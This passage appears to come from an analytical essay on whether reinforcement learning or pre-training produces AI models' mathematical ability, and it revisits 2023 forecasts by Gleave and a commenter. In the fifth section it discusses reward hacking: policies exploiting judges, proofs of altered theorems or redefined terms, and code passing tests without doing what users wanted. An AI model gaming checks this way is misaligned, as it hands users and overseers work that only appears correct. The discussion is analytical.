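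The mathematical results support the positive half of this view, since Lean checks proofs without relying on anyone's opinion of them. The claim about a ceiling is harder to defend as a general rule, because raters' choices were enough to teach a simulated robot backflips. Human judgment limits training when judges can't recognise improvement, which can happen well before or well after a model surpasses them at the task. The systems that solve open problems also still depend on human data, as they start from models trained on human text and use definitions and theorems that mathematicians wrote in Lean.

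The opposing view is that pre-training limits what a model can do, and reinforcement learning only helps it reach that limit. The main evidence is Yang Yue and colleagues' finding that base models often catch up with reinforcement-trained ones when given many attempts. OpenAI's position is milder, in that it expects better pre-training to provide a stronger foundation for reasoning. GPT-4.5's gains in mathematics are consistent with this, but its scores also show that a much larger model can remain far behind a smaller one with reasoning training.

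A developer could test the stronger version by sampling the base model behind a system that has solved open problems many thousands of times on those same problems and checking the proofs with Lean. If any were correct, that would show that pre-training had already supplied the ability. If none were, the result would be less informative, because correct proofs might be too rare to appear in any practical number of samples.

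### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

Gleave predicted that greatly outperforming people would take many more steps of reinforcement learning, and this has held up well in mathematics. GPT-4.5 had RLHF and more pre-training than its predecessors, but a smaller reasoning model still beat it easily on competition problems. The systems that later solved open problems came after companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. This doesn't prove that the extra training was necessary, since those systems were also allowed to do more thinking and searching.

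He was less accurate about how answers would be judged. He expected developers to rely on a model of the raters, but in mathematics and much of programming they could check answers with programs instead. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what an equally long run of RLHF would do, and these results leave his warning about exploited reward models largely untested.

Replacing raters with programs doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge. Adamczewski and Bloom chose a proof checker designed to withstand deliberate cheating. It rejects a submission that proves a theorem slightly different from the one asked for, or that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Mathematics is unusual in allowing such strict checks. A policy that writes software may be able to pass a set of tests without doing what the user wanted.

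The commenter's expectation that RLHF would be enough looks weaker for mathematics than for breadth of knowledge and for persuasion, where prompting alone produced a result that experts could not match. The commenter may still have been partly right about where mathematical ability comes from. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's rare successes reliable, the ability came from pre-training, even if making it useful took the long training Gleave expected.

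Both forecasts are hardest to judge in fields where no program can check the work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the toughest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Developers who want a model to plan weddings better still need people, or a model of people, to compare its plans.
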